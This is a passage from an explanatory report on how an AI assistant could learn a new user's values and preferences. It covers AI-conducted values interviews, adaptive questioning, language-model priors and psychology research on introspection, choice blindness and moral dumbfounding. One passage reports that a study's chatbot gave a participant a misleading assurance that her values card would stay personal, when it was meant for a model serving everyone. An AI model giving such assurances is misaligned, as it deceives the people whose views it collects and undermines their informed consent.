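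Klingefjord and colleagues define a value unusually concretely, as a criterion people use in choosing that matters for more than getting the choice made. If you are picking a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, you might check that it is open and that it allows for intimacy, but only the second reflects what you care about. Honesty is several values under this definition. One of their cards is about matching one's claims to the evidence, another about noticing how one's words could mislead, and a third about whether what one says feels true to oneself. If Ines told an assistant that she valued honesty, each card would lead it to correct her differently.

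People don't usually talk about their values like this, so the chatbot has several ways to help them do it. It can ask what good thing a rule is meant to protect, or ask the person to describe a time when they lived by the value. If they can't think of one, it can ask about someone they admire and what that person would pay attention to.

In one published interview, a chatbot asked a participant what ChatGPT should consider when a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion asks for advice. The participant first answered with a slogan, saying that life is sacred, that the girl shouldn't do it, and that "You would be committing murder". When the chatbot asked for a personal story, she replied with a commandment. Asked again, she said that she had once thought she was pregnant, while at college, and would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself then. When the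 chatbot asked what stood out about that time, she said that her faith had since matured and she was no longer pro-choice. She remembered how scared and worried she had been, and said that she now thought about how others would feel. Later she added that the Bible guides her in almost any circumstance.

The chatbot then showed her a card called "Religious Adherence". It lists feelings of loyalty and blessing, situations in which the user's religious beliefs guide decisions, actions that fit those beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them. An assistant could do more with this than with the slogan. But the card leaves out her fear, her concern for others and her change of mind, all of which she mentioned when the chatbot asked what she paid attention to. She had never mentioned loyalty or blessing. Those words may have come from an earlier participant, because the software looked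 for a similar existing card before it showed anyone a new one.

She answered "Yes exactly", provided that the person asking was a Christian, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card was personal and wouldn't guide conversations with all users, but she still said no. It then asked whether the card was right for her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she replied "Yes but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot ended the interview there, and the transcript shows no revised card. Its assurance was misleading, because the study was collecting cards for a model that would serve everyone. A personal assistant could have given that assurance truthfully, and her condition would have mattered only when she asked on behalf of someone else, such as a Muslim friend.

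Klingefjord and colleagues tried the procedure on 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants could choose the abortion question, one about a boy who won't do his homework, or one about the weapons that rioters used on January 6. The median time was 15 minutes, including judging other people's cards. Ninety-seven per cent of participants arrived at a card, and 89.1 per cent felt well represented. People who had opened with slogans felt as well represented as everyone else.

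So people accept this kind of interview, but the trial doesn't show that the cards are accurate. Li and colleagues tested whether their transcripts predicted people's judgements of new cases, but Klingefjord and colleagues did not test their cards this way. People might approve a card because it is flattering or vague, or because they have already spent 15 minutes on it. The people who wrote paragraphs for Li and colleagues were satisfied too, until they saw the test cases. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) treats participants' ratings of their interviews with an AI as evidence of comfort and clarity, but not of whether the interviews collected accurate or complete information.

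### Explaining one judgement at a time

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) combined examples with conversation and tested the result on new cases. Its method, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, is for people who want a computer agent to act on some value, such as respect, but first have to work out what they mean by it.

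In the first study, 21 people from a university watched a simulated farm, a small grid divided equally among four agents. They judged whether one agent was behaving respectfully as it picked apples and collected garbage. They first watched a few clips of very different behaviour and explained their verdict on each in one to three sentences. GPT-4 Turbo then suggested features that might explain their verdicts, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and others they could consider, such as whether it stole apples. Participants could change their verdicts and explain the clips again, though only seven did. The system then asked them about a case where its prediction was uncertain. Finally, a language model given the whole exchange as instructions predicted whether each person would find the agent respectful in new clips.

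Participants used 12 criteria for respect in total, and only two people relied on exactly the same set. Some minded if the agent entered a neighbour's orchard, while others excused it if the neighbour had trespassed first. The model's predictions were 68 per cent accurate, on a measure that gives respectful and disrespectful clips equal weight. A simpler version, which had only what participants had written before the reflection began, reached 59 per cent. In the second study, nine people decided whether a self-driving car should swerve in a series of unavoidable accidents, and the figures were 65 and 53 per cent. Blair and colleagues credit the improvement to reflection, but the simpler version may have done worse just because it had less information.

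Labelling is a stronger alternative to the dialogue. After the dialogue, participants labelled 50 cases without giving reasons, and Blair and colleagues trained a small neural network for each person on 30 of that person's labels. The networks were less accurate than the dialogue on respect, at 59 per cent, but far more accurate on car accidents, at 79 per cent compared with the dialogue's 65. Labelling was also faster. The dialogue about accidents took 18 minutes on average, while 30 labels took about seven, estimated from the time participants spent on all 50.

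The networks had the advantage of receiving each accident as a ready-made list of 26 numbers, and their accuracy fell to 67 per cent when they had to work from pictures. It also helped that participants could settle on their rules during the dialogue, before they labelled anything. Nine people are also too few to decide the matter. Even so, the contrast makes sense, because examples seem to work well when designers already know which features of a case matter, whereas conversation helps to discover them. Being corrected is probably more like respect than like a car accident, because nobody has a list of what makes a correction welcome.

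### Whether people want an interview

New users also have to be willing to sit through an interview. In Germany in the autumn of 2025, Wuttke and colleagues randomly assigned 1,039 people to discuss migration with an AI interviewer by voice, by chat, or by whichever they preferred. Participants then completed a standard survey on the same subject. Only 571 remained in the analysis. For about a quarter of the original group, the researchers couldn't match the interview to the survey, because participants had to type an identification number by hand. Many others didn't finish, especially if they had to use voice.

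The interviews lasted about ten minutes on average. People who completed one rated it as more motivating and engaging than the survey, and a large majority said it captured their views better. The transcripts give some support to this. Supporters of two German parties, the SPD and the FDP, gave fairly similar average answers on an 11-point scale about restricting immigration. But in the interviews, social cohesion made up 19 per cent of what SPD supporters talked about, compared with 9 per cent for FDP supporters.

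Yet many participants said they would rather have the standard survey next time. Those who had typed were the most likely to say this, and their replies had grown shorter after about the tenth exchange. Speaking was less tiring and produced twice as many words. People who had chosen voice themselves strongly preferred the interview to the survey, but most people who had a choice picked chat.

The ratings probably make the interview look more appealing than it is. They leave out the people who gave up, who presumably liked it least. Everyone also did the interview before the survey, so the survey may have seemed duller because it repeated topics they had just covered. And unlike new users of an assistant, the participants were survey panel members who had signed up to answer questions.

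A newer model doesn't necessarily interview better. Wuttke and colleagues had written their instructions for GPT-4o. When they tried GPT-5 just before the study, it lost focus and asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became far too long, so they went back to GPT-4o. The instructions may not have suited GPT-5, and both models are old by now, but a company would still have to test its interviewer again each time it changed the model. Human interviewers may not do much better than an AI. *AInterviewer* (2026) compared an AI with trained people, both using chat, and found no significant difference in how relevant or specific the answers were, though with only 40 participants it could easily have missed one.

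For Ines, the company could reasonably start with a form, because it already knows the main positions on being corrected. If she chooses "only when it affects what I am working on", the company could show her two or three examples and let her say why she likes or dislikes them. An interview should be short and optional, and could wait until she has used the assistant for a while. It should cover decisions the assistant will face, and the company should check any summary against a few new cases before storing it. This plan draws on separate experiments, none of which compared all four methods for learning how people want an assistant to treat them.

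| Way of asking | User's effort | What it captures | How it fails | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed form | Seconds per question | Positions the designers expected, in a form that allows comparison | Identical answers can hide different reasons, and unlisted concerns don't appear | *VISTA*: a numerical summary of survey answers steered a model at least as well as the answers themselves |
| Paragraph by the user | A few minutes of fairly hard thought | Wishes and conditions in the user's own words | Writers forget cases and overrate how much they have covered | Li and colleagues: slightly worse than no information for email addresses |
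| Labelled examples | About 15 seconds each | Reactions the user may be unable to describe | No reasons, and the company needs suitable examples | Blair and colleagues: with 30 labels, 79% accuracy on car accidents but 59% on respect |
| Interview by a language model | Five minutes to an hour | Reasons, exceptions and things the user hadn't considered | People tire or drop out, and a summary can add or omit things | Blair and colleagues: 68% on respect, 65% on car accidents. Li and colleagues: no proven gain over a paragraph on stealing bread |

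## Choosing the next question when few will be answered

Besides asking Ines about correcting mistakes, the company might ask how much detail she likes and whether the assistant may joke. Each question uses up some of her patience. If she will answer only a handful, the company should prefer questions whose answers also help it predict how she would answer the rest.

Two studies of product search give a rough idea of how many questions people will answer. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people answered between 2 and 48 questions per product, with a median of 7, and about half said afterwards that they would be willing to answer 6 to 10. The 21 crowd workers in *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020) answered a median of 12, spending about five seconds on each. Someone who has just signed up to get help with an email is probably less patient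 than either group.

The company can't simply leave the choice of questions to a language model. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) let 21 models ask simulated users up to five questions before answering a problem, a limit chosen as a realistic demand on people's attention. The models asked fewer than 1.5 on average. In 29 per cent of the combinations of model and task, their replies suited the users worse than a generic reply. Models that asked more questions tended to do better. Newer models may have improved, but the result explains why researchers looked for an explicit rule.

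### How much one answer tells

The usual rule comes from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If p is the probability that a user wants something, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when the chances are even and 0 when the company is certain. The expected information gain of a question is the amount by which its answer will reduce entropy on average:

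gain = H before asking − Σ P(answer) × H after that answer

Suppose the company knows what 100 earlier users wanted (the numbers are invented). Forty wanted both detail and worked examples, 10 wanted only detail, 10 only examples, and 40 neither. Before Ines answers anything, the probability that she wants examples is 50 in 100, or 0.5, so the entropy of whether she wants them is 1 bit.

The company asks about detail, and she says yes. Of the 50 earlier users who wanted detail, 40 also wanted examples, so the probability rises to 0.8. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

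P(examples | detail) = P(detail | examples) × P(examples) / P(detail) = 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8

The entropy falls to 0.72 bits. If she had said no, the probability would have fallen to 0.2, which also leaves 0.72 bits. The question about detail is therefore expected to give 0.28 bits of information about examples, even though the company never mentioned them.

Now suppose that half of each group also likes jokes. Under a simpler rule, uncertainty sampling, the company asks about whichever preference it is least sure of. This rule leaves detail and jokes tied, because the chances are even for both. But an answer about jokes wouldn't help the company predict whether the user likes detail or examples, so under a rule that counts what it would learn about the remaining preferences, the company asks about detail.

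Neither rule accounts for how much harm a mistake would do. An unwanted joke wastes a few seconds of Ines's time, while an assistant that wrongly keeps quiet about an error in her tax return could do her much more harm. A company would want to give more weight to the preferences where a mistake would be most harmful.

### Learning from earlier users

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to 15 preferences at a time. Its system, CAPE, first appeared in February.

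CAPE starts with the complete profiles of earlier users, which record what each person cared about and at what level, from 1 to 5. For each preference, it fits a regression, a formula that predicts that preference from the others. The formulas might show that people who dislike a conversational tone tend to want formal definitions. Together they contain about 12,000 adjustable numbers, far fewer than language models have.

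When a new user arrives, CAPE starts from the average profile, which is also what it could offer someone who answers nothing. It asks about one preference, and the user gives a level or says that she has no strong preference. CAPE then updates its picture of her. If z stands for the kind of user she is, and v for her answer to question a, the general form of the update is

P(z | all answers) ∝ P(v | a, z) × P(z | earlier answers)

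After each answer, CAPE assigns a higher probability to the kinds of user likely to have given it. It then scores the remaining questions and asks another, stopping after five. Finally, it predicts the user's whole profile, including the preferences it didn't ask about, and a language model uses the profile to write the reply.

In one example, two users wanted to know why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE asked both about a conversational tone. One rated it 5 and the other 1, so CAPE next asked the first about humour and the second about formal definitions. In five questions, it found all three things each user cared about.

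Bose and colleagues compared CAPE with reinforcement learning, in which a language model learned to ask questions by trial and error. The model received one score for the final reply and was not told which questions had helped. There are more than a million ways to ask five of 20 possible questions in order, so this was very little feedback to learn from. On mathematics problems, the model ended up asking everyone the same questions.

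Each method was scored on a scale where a generic reply gets 0 and a reply written with full knowledge of the user's preferences gets 100.

| Type of problem | Average profile, no questions | Reinforcement learning, five questions | CAPE, five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73.2 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| Mathematics | 74.3 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| Social situations | 82.1 | 71.3 | 87.3 |
| Common sense | 72.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 |
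| Mean | 75.5 | 68.5 | 80.8 |

In the paper's headline comparison, CAPE scored 80.8 after asking five questions, against 68.5. Giving everyone the average profile scored 75.5 without asking anything, so the five questions added about five points. Most of the benefit came from knowing what people in general want, as it did when Chen and colleagues predicted PRISM ratings.

Choosing questions carefully helped even less. When CAPE asked random questions but drew the same kind of inferences from the answers, its replies scored within 0.01 points of those it gave under the best selection rule, on a five-point scale. That difference is no larger than the variation between runs. By another measure, five well-chosen questions did as well as six random ones. Bose and colleagues conclude that what a system infers from an answer matters far more than which question it asked. They predict that the choice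 will matter more when fewer questions can be asked, as on a sign-up screen.

Language models invented CAPE's users, played them and judged the replies, so CAPE learned which preferences go together in invented characters. Real people may be less consistent. The preferences also concerned how to explain things, such as tone and pace. It is not known whether a taste for blunt correction goes with anything else a company could ask about.

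### When there are no earlier users

CAPE needs complete profiles, which a company doesn't have when it launches a product or adds a new kind of question. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, October 2026) instead gets the starting guess, which statisticians call a prior, from a language model.

The method represents a user's preferences as weights on the features of an option, such as its price or travel time. A language model can't sensibly guess these weights directly, because they have no natural units. Arcanjo and colleagues therefore ask it about trade-offs. For a survey of Swiss travellers, they described a person in a sentence (a woman of 39 to 54, say, commuting in second class) and asked how many francs she would pay to save an hour. If the model answered 30, to take an invented figure, a 20-minute delay would count as much as 10 francs on the fare. A program converts such answers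 into weights, β, and predicts her choice among options with features x:

P(chooses option j) = exp(xⱼ · β) / Σ exp(xₗ · β)

The sum runs over all the options. The program treats the weights as the centre of a bell curve that is wide enough for a few real choices to shift, and it updates them by Bayes' rule after each choice. Where features could not sensibly be measured in money, the model rated them from −100 to 100. A company would probably need such a scale for corrections, since few people could put a price on being contradicted.

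The test used seven existing datasets in which real people had chosen between means of transport, cars, beers or credit cards. Before the program had seen any of a person's choices, the language model's guess predicted them better than an uninformed start on all seven datasets, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The uninformed start was easy to beat, and on two datasets it did worse than chance. Arcanjo and colleagues also worked out how many people a company would have to survey to match the language model's guess. It would need between about 6 and 40 on a measure that penalises confident mistakes. On plain accuracy it would need at most about six, except for beer, where it would need about 65.

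A company with millions of users can easily survey a hundred of them, so it needs the language model's guess only briefly. The guess also contains little information about the individual. On most datasets it was about as useful when the model had no information about the person, which suggests that the model mainly contributed general knowledge, such as how travellers weigh time against money. Its general knowledge of how people want an assistant to treat them has not been tested.

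Arcanjo and colleagues also had the model estimate its own uncertainty. On the Swiss data, they had to widen the ranges it gave about 16-fold before the system learned from new choices as fast as it did with a fixed, wide range. An overconfident starting guess is hard to correct, which matters most for the people it describes wrongly.

### People who don't fit the pattern

In the invented example, the company now assumes that Ines wants worked examples. That assumption would be wrong for 10 of the 50 earlier users who wanted detail, and Ines may be like those 10. The same can happen with values. A company might learn that devout users usually want their beliefs left alone, and then misjudge a devout user who enjoys having hers challenged.

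People who design recommender systems call such users "grey sheep". *Leveraging Deep Learning Techniques on Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2023) calls them a severe problem for any method that makes predictions from similar people, because few people are similar to them. A good average can hide poor results for these users. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) analysed a dataset in which the majority's preference matched one simulated user's choices 93 per cent of the time and another's only 33 per cent. They count anyone below 50 per cent as a minority user and report results for each user as well as the average. Their comparison of methods also suggests a conflict, since those that adapted well to new users with little data tended to serve minority users badly. CAPE's 80.8 is also an average, so its results for some users could have been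 much worse.

More questions can correct the profile, but the selection rule may not select the right ones. After Ines's answer about detail, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain about examples and a full bit about jokes, so uncertainty sampling would select the question about jokes next. The question about examples would expose the mistake, but it is put off because its answer already looks likely. A company could reserve one question to ask Ines directly about the confident guess that would do the most harm if it were wrong.

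It could also learn from her reactions. Suppose that users who want examples ask the assistant to leave one out a fifth of the time, and users who don't want them do so four-fifths of the time. Each request then divides the odds that Ines wants examples by four. If the company starts with a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, one request lowers the probability to 0.5 and a second lowers it to 0.2. If the company had started with a language model's overconfident guess of 0.98, the probability after two requests would still be about 0.75.

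If none of the 100 earlier users had wanted detail without examples, simple counting would have given that combination a probability of zero, and no number of complaints could have raised it. The company should therefore leave some probability for every combination and learn from a varied group of people. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) reaches a related conclusion mathematically. When earlier users' preferences vary in every direction that could change the best reply, even a simple learner's total shortfall stays below a fixed limit. Otherwise, it keeps growing, though more and more slowly.

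All this assumes that Ines notices when the profile is wrong and objects, and being asked questions may make that less likely. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or a flat, with an AI assistant. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. This half felt better understood, but they spent less time checking the replies and more often accepted them unchanged, even when a reply broke one of the stated requirements. They were especially likely to miss mistakes in the parts of the decision that the questions had covered. The replies they received also fitted their stated preferences, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a better answer, and it didn't test wrong guesses about preferences. Still, a company that has asked Ines five questions shouldn't take her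 silence afterwards as evidence that it has understood her.

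## Checking whether people know what they value

All these ways of asking assume that Ines knows what she values and only has to report it, which may not be true. People can follow a rule without being able to put it into words. For example, English speakers say "a big red ball" and notice that "a red big ball" sounds wrong, but few of them could state the rule for ordering adjectives.

Values may work in the same way. A person who has a value shows it in what she does, admires and regrets. She recognises it if she can pick it out when somebody else describes it, and articulates it if she can find the words unaided. An empty text box tests only whether Ines can articulate her values. If she leaves it blank, the company can't tell whether she is indifferent to honesty or has never had to say what it means to her. If she answers fluently, the company still can't be sure she has the value, since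 people might speak well about a value that makes no difference to their lives.

### Knowing what caused a judgement

Psychologists have mostly studied the related question of whether people know why they judged or chose as they did. The best-known sceptics are Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was of the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said it had not.

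In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the word pairs doubled the share of students giving the hinted answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. When asked why they had said "Tide", students replied that their mother used it or that they liked the box. These reasons may have been partly true, since the 10 per cent baseline suggests that about half of those who gave the hinted answer didn't need the hint. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the reasons people gave may often have mattered more than the influence they didn't notice.

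Their theory is that people explain their own judgements much as an outsider would, by working out what would plausibly cause them. A stocking's knit or weave is a plausible reason for liking it, but its place on the table isn't. They don't claim that such explanations are always wrong. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the theory by giving women a job applicant's file and varying five facts in it, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated her on four qualities and said how much each fact had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed what the effects would be.

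The women's explanations of how they judged the applicant's intelligence correlated 0.94 with the real effects of the facts, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked her, and close to zero for her sympathy and flexibility. The outsiders were about as accurate as the women on all four judgments. If the women had been observing their own minds, they should have done better than people who were guessing.

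One weakness of this argument is that the correlations compare group averages, so they would not detect whether a woman knew that spilled coffee bothered her more than it bothered others. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that the women had some access to their own reasons.

In a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks objected to the stocking study. Shoppers tend to examine goods one after another, often from left to right, and may keep the latest pair unless it seems worse than the best so far. If the stockings are identical, a shopper who follows this rule from left to right will choose the pair on the far right. She has been comparing quality, so "quality" is a fair explanation of her choice, and asking her about position would not reveal the rule she used. More generally, Newell and Shanks want researchers to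 ask about the belief that actually guided the choice, and to ask soon enough and carefully enough to detect it.

### Comparing reported weights with actual choices

In a fairer test, researchers show people the possible reasons, ask how much weight they gave each one, and then work out the actual weights from their choices. In 1971, Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed early studies of this kind, most of them with clinical psychologists or stockbrokers, and found serious discrepancies between the stated and actual weights. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that nearly all the studies found at least some agreement. They attributed the agreement to training, since a stockbroker can recite the rules for assessing a share without observing how he applies them.

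Newer results are much more favourable to self-knowledge. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people in all. In three of the studies, each participant made 100 choices, either between two homes to rent or between two films, using a table that compared the options on nine features, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then rated how much they had cared about each feature. Only about 40 per cent of them had weighed all the features and added them up, as earlier researchers had assumed everybody does. Morris and colleagues therefore allowed for shortcuts, such as choosing by a single feature, when they estimated how much weight each participant had given each feature.

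The correlation between each person's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. When asked to predict the result for homes, 147 decision scientists guessed 0.44 on average. Participants also did better than observers who saw all of their choices and earned money for accuracy, whose correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Morris and colleagues can't rule out that participants relied on memories the observers lacked, rather than on observing their own thoughts. A company needn't settle this, because in either case the user knows more about her choices than someone who has only watched them.

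About half the participants in the studies of homes used a single feature, so they only had to name it. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. A more serious problem is that individuals ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no measure tested, including questionnaires about self-insight, predicted who would be accurate. A company therefore can't find its most reliable users by asking them how well they know themselves.

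The task also made self-knowledge easier than it would be for a new user of an assistant. Participants saw every feature named in a table, were told to notice how they were choosing, and answered the questions straight after making 100 choices. Ines, on her first day, has no choices to look back on, and an assistant's replies aren't labelled by how factual or cautious they are. The missing labels may be one reason why priorities and ratings matched so poorly in the PRISM data.

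### Causes and values

Neither side in this debate was studying values such as honesty or loyalty. Nisbett and Wilson deny that people can observe the process that leads to a judgement, but they accept that people know their own evaluations, emotions and plans better than an observer does. The stocking study therefore gives no reason to doubt a statement such as "People should be honest with me", which expresses an evaluation. If Ines says "I disliked that reply because it wasn't honest", she is making a claim about a cause, and she could easily be wrong if the reply was also curt.

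The two kinds of claim overlap. A value is supposed to matter across many situations, so when Ines claims one, she is also making a rough prediction about herself. If honesty never affected what she chose, admired or regretted, we would doubt that she valued it. Evidence about causes is therefore relevant, but it can't settle on its own whether someone holds a value. A manager might favour attractive applicants without noticing and still value fairness. She would presumably be unhappy to find out, and might want an assistant that helped her stop.

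The company can therefore give a lot of weight to what Ines says she endorses, and less to her explanation of why she gave a particular reply a thumbs-down. It should also be cautious about her predictions of how much correction she will put up with.

### Defending an answer one never gave

Experiments on choice blindness cast doubt even on what people say they endorse. Choice blindness is the failure to notice that you have received something other than what you chose. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* recounts the first such experiment, in which participants picked the more attractive of two women's faces. The experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Participants missed 87 per cent of the swaps when they happened, and some explained their choice by citing features that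 only the rejected face had.

People may not care much which of two strangers is prettier, but Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) also tried the trick on moral opinions, in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be free to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

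Some of the statements on the first page of the survey were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed different statements underneath. The experimenter then asked them to turn back, read three of their answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three statements now had the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that email surveillance should be forbidden found the same mark beside a statement that it should be permitted. To prevent misunderstandings, the experimenter also summarised each answer, asking for example "so you do agree that…?"

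Participants corrected 44 per cent of the reversed principles and 50 per cent of the reversed issues, counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Independent raters who did not know the original answers read what participants had said. By their ratings, 53 per cent of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

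People missed some reversals of strong opinions, including nearly a third of those where the original answer was at the very end of the scale. The reversals they missed had moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals, but people were more likely to notice one when their original answer to that statement was far from neutral. Among politically active people, those who rated current issues noticed more often than those who rated principles.

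So people can argue convincingly for a position they didn't hold a few minutes earlier. They can also fail to notice that an answer isn't theirs, which is a bigger problem for a company that wants to rely on users recognising their own answers. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that the participants had no real attitudes or that survey scales are meaningless. They suggest that moral opinions are more flexible than most theories allow, and that people partly form them by arguing for them.

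The experiment may show less than this about values. Participants were looking at their own marks on a survey they had just filled in, and they had no reason to suspect a trick. Even those who objected usually assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Participants could therefore have accepted the reversed answers because they trusted the record, even if they had opinions of their own. Many of the statements also set two values against each other. Someone who cares about both privacy and public safety can argue sincerely for or against surveillance. The reversal changes her judgment about which should take priority, and people may hold such judgments less firmly than the values themselves.

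The result is still a reason to distrust confirmation screens. If an assistant tells Ines "You prefer gentle corrections. Is that right?", her "yes" is weak evidence, because she may trust the profile more than her own memory. The "Yes exactly" that Klingefjord and colleagues' participant gave to her values card is weak evidence for the same reason. The company would learn more by showing Ines two summaries, telling her that only one comes from her answers, and asking which fits her better. If she often picked the wrong one, the company would know not to rely on her approval of a summary that does come from her answers.

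### Condemning something without a reason

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, describe people who hold firmly to a moral judgement while admitting, with some puzzlement, that they can't support it. In their best-known story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once while on holiday, using two forms of contraception. They enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer asked students whether this was all right and then argued against their objections. When students mentioned the risk of birth defects, for example, the interviewer reminded them that Julie and Mark had used contraception. Many ended up saying that they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew that it was.

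Jonathan Haidt, the psychologist who made the story famous, told Sommers (2005) in an interview that knowing something is wrong and explaining why are "completely separate processes". Some participants were flustered when they ran out of reasons, but others were what his student Scott Murphy called "comfortably dumbfounded". *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) describes studies like this as a central motivation for the theory that moral judgement comes from fast, unconscious intuition. If this interpretation is right, dumbfounding is a clear case of holding a moral conviction without being able to explain it.

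The evidence for such an influential idea was thin. Björklund and colleagues had presented it in a report from a university psychology department. *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), a doctoral thesis, describes the direct evidence as limited to that study. The study's 31 participants were all students at the University of Virginia. The share who accepted the siblings' behaviour rose from 20 per cent at first to 32 per cent at the end, so 68 per cent still condemned it.

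Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that most of those people had reasons all along. The interviewer treated the story as harmless, but readers may not have believed that it was. When 24 students rated how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100, the claim that the siblings would keep the secret averaged 83. The claim that their relationship wouldn't suffer averaged 25, and the claim that nobody would suffer bad consequences averaged 20.

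Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students in much the same way as in the original study. Twenty-one condemned the siblings, and none changed their minds after hearing the counterarguments. Fifteen of the 21 chose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which made them look dumbfounded. Yet all 21 also said they couldn't believe there would be no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the conflict, the students admitted they had been wrong to drop their reasons. Most said they had felt pressed to, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur.

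In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to object. Fourteen believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm is acceptable if it harms nobody. Four of them still said the siblings' behaviour was not all right. In interviews, one explained that he had only meant to describe what society thinks, and two resolved the conflict by changing one of their answers. The fourth kept his judgement but had nothing to support it, so the researchers put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53.

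That figure makes dumbfounding look rarer than the evidence warrants, because only 14 people could have qualified. The two who changed their answers had also held a judgement that conflicted with their stated principles until somebody pointed out the conflict. If we count them, three of the 14 had condemned the siblings without a reason they accepted, but a group of 14 is too small to show whether that is rare or common. Royzman and colleagues also concede that people may expect harm because they already think an act is wrong. Even so, their interviews make it hard to take "I don't know, it's just wrong" as proof that a person has no reasons.

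An AI interviewer could make the same mistake as the original interviewer. Suppose Ines says that the assistant must never write messages in her mother's name. The assistant points out that her mother has agreed to it and that nobody would be deceived. If Ines gives up and says she just doesn't like it, the assistant shouldn't record that she has no reason, let alone that she has no real objection. It can follow her rule without knowing the reason. It would need the reason only to judge whether the rule covers other cases, such as messages in her sister's name, and it could ask her about those directly.

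### A list or a conversation

The sociologist Stephen Vaisey argues that fixed-choice questions can reveal values that interviews miss. In *Motivation and justification* (2009) he used the National Study of Youth and Religion, which followed a group of American teenagers over several years. The teenagers who were interviewed generally couldn't state clear principles for telling right from wrong. But the survey also asked what they would do if they were unsure what was right, and offered four main answers: do what would make them happy, do what would help them get ahead, follow the advice of a parent or another adult they respected, or do what they thought God or scripture required. Their answers predicted their later behaviour.

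Vaisey explains this by distinguishing "practical" thinking, which guides what people do, from "discursive" thinking, which they use to explain and justify it. He compares an interview to describing a suspect to a police artist, and a survey to picking the suspect out of a line-up, which most witnesses find easier. His evidence is especially relevant to onboarding because it concerns moral outlooks and he tested the answers against what people did later. It is the most direct support in this debate for the idea that people can have and recognise a value without being able to put it into words.

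Just as a witness may pick somebody from a line-up that doesn't include the culprit, a teenager guided mainly by loyalty to her friends may have picked an answer even though none would have fitted. And even when an answer predicts behaviour, the value may not have caused it. A teenager who chose the answer about God probably had religious parents and friends, who would have influenced her behaviour whatever she ticked. Statistical adjustments can account for those influences only as far as the survey measured them.

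Allison Pugh, another sociologist, defended interviews in 2013, arguing that Vaisey had too narrow a view of what they are for. A good interviewer listens to people's stories, jokes, metaphors and hesitations as well as the principles they state, and treats contradictions as information. Pugh says this can reveal how people would like others to see them, the categories in which they think, strong feelings they may not name, and how they feel about their own feelings. For example, someone might insist that she doesn't mind criticism and then tell an angry story about a colleague who criticised her. A survey would record only that she doesn't mind, but Pugh would want to understand why she feels she ought not to.

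Vaisey and Pugh are partly answering different questions. Vaisey shows that people's stated principles are a poor guide to their values, and Pugh agrees that an interviewer shouldn't simply accept those statements. They disagree about whether an interpretation of the rest of the conversation can be trusted. Pugh's case rests on how much a skilled interpreter can understand. Vaisey tested a prediction that could have failed, and that counts for more for a company that needs to know how Ines will want its assistant to behave.

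The results also depend on who interprets the answers. Pugh has in mind a trained researcher who can spend weeks on a set of transcripts, but a company would leave the job to a language model. The "Religious Adherence" card left out the participant's fear and her change of mind, both of which Pugh would have looked for. The hour-long AI interviews described earlier didn't show how people would decide particular dilemmas. Language models may get better at this kind of listening, but good interviews by sociologists are not evidence that they have.

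### Recognition first, then words

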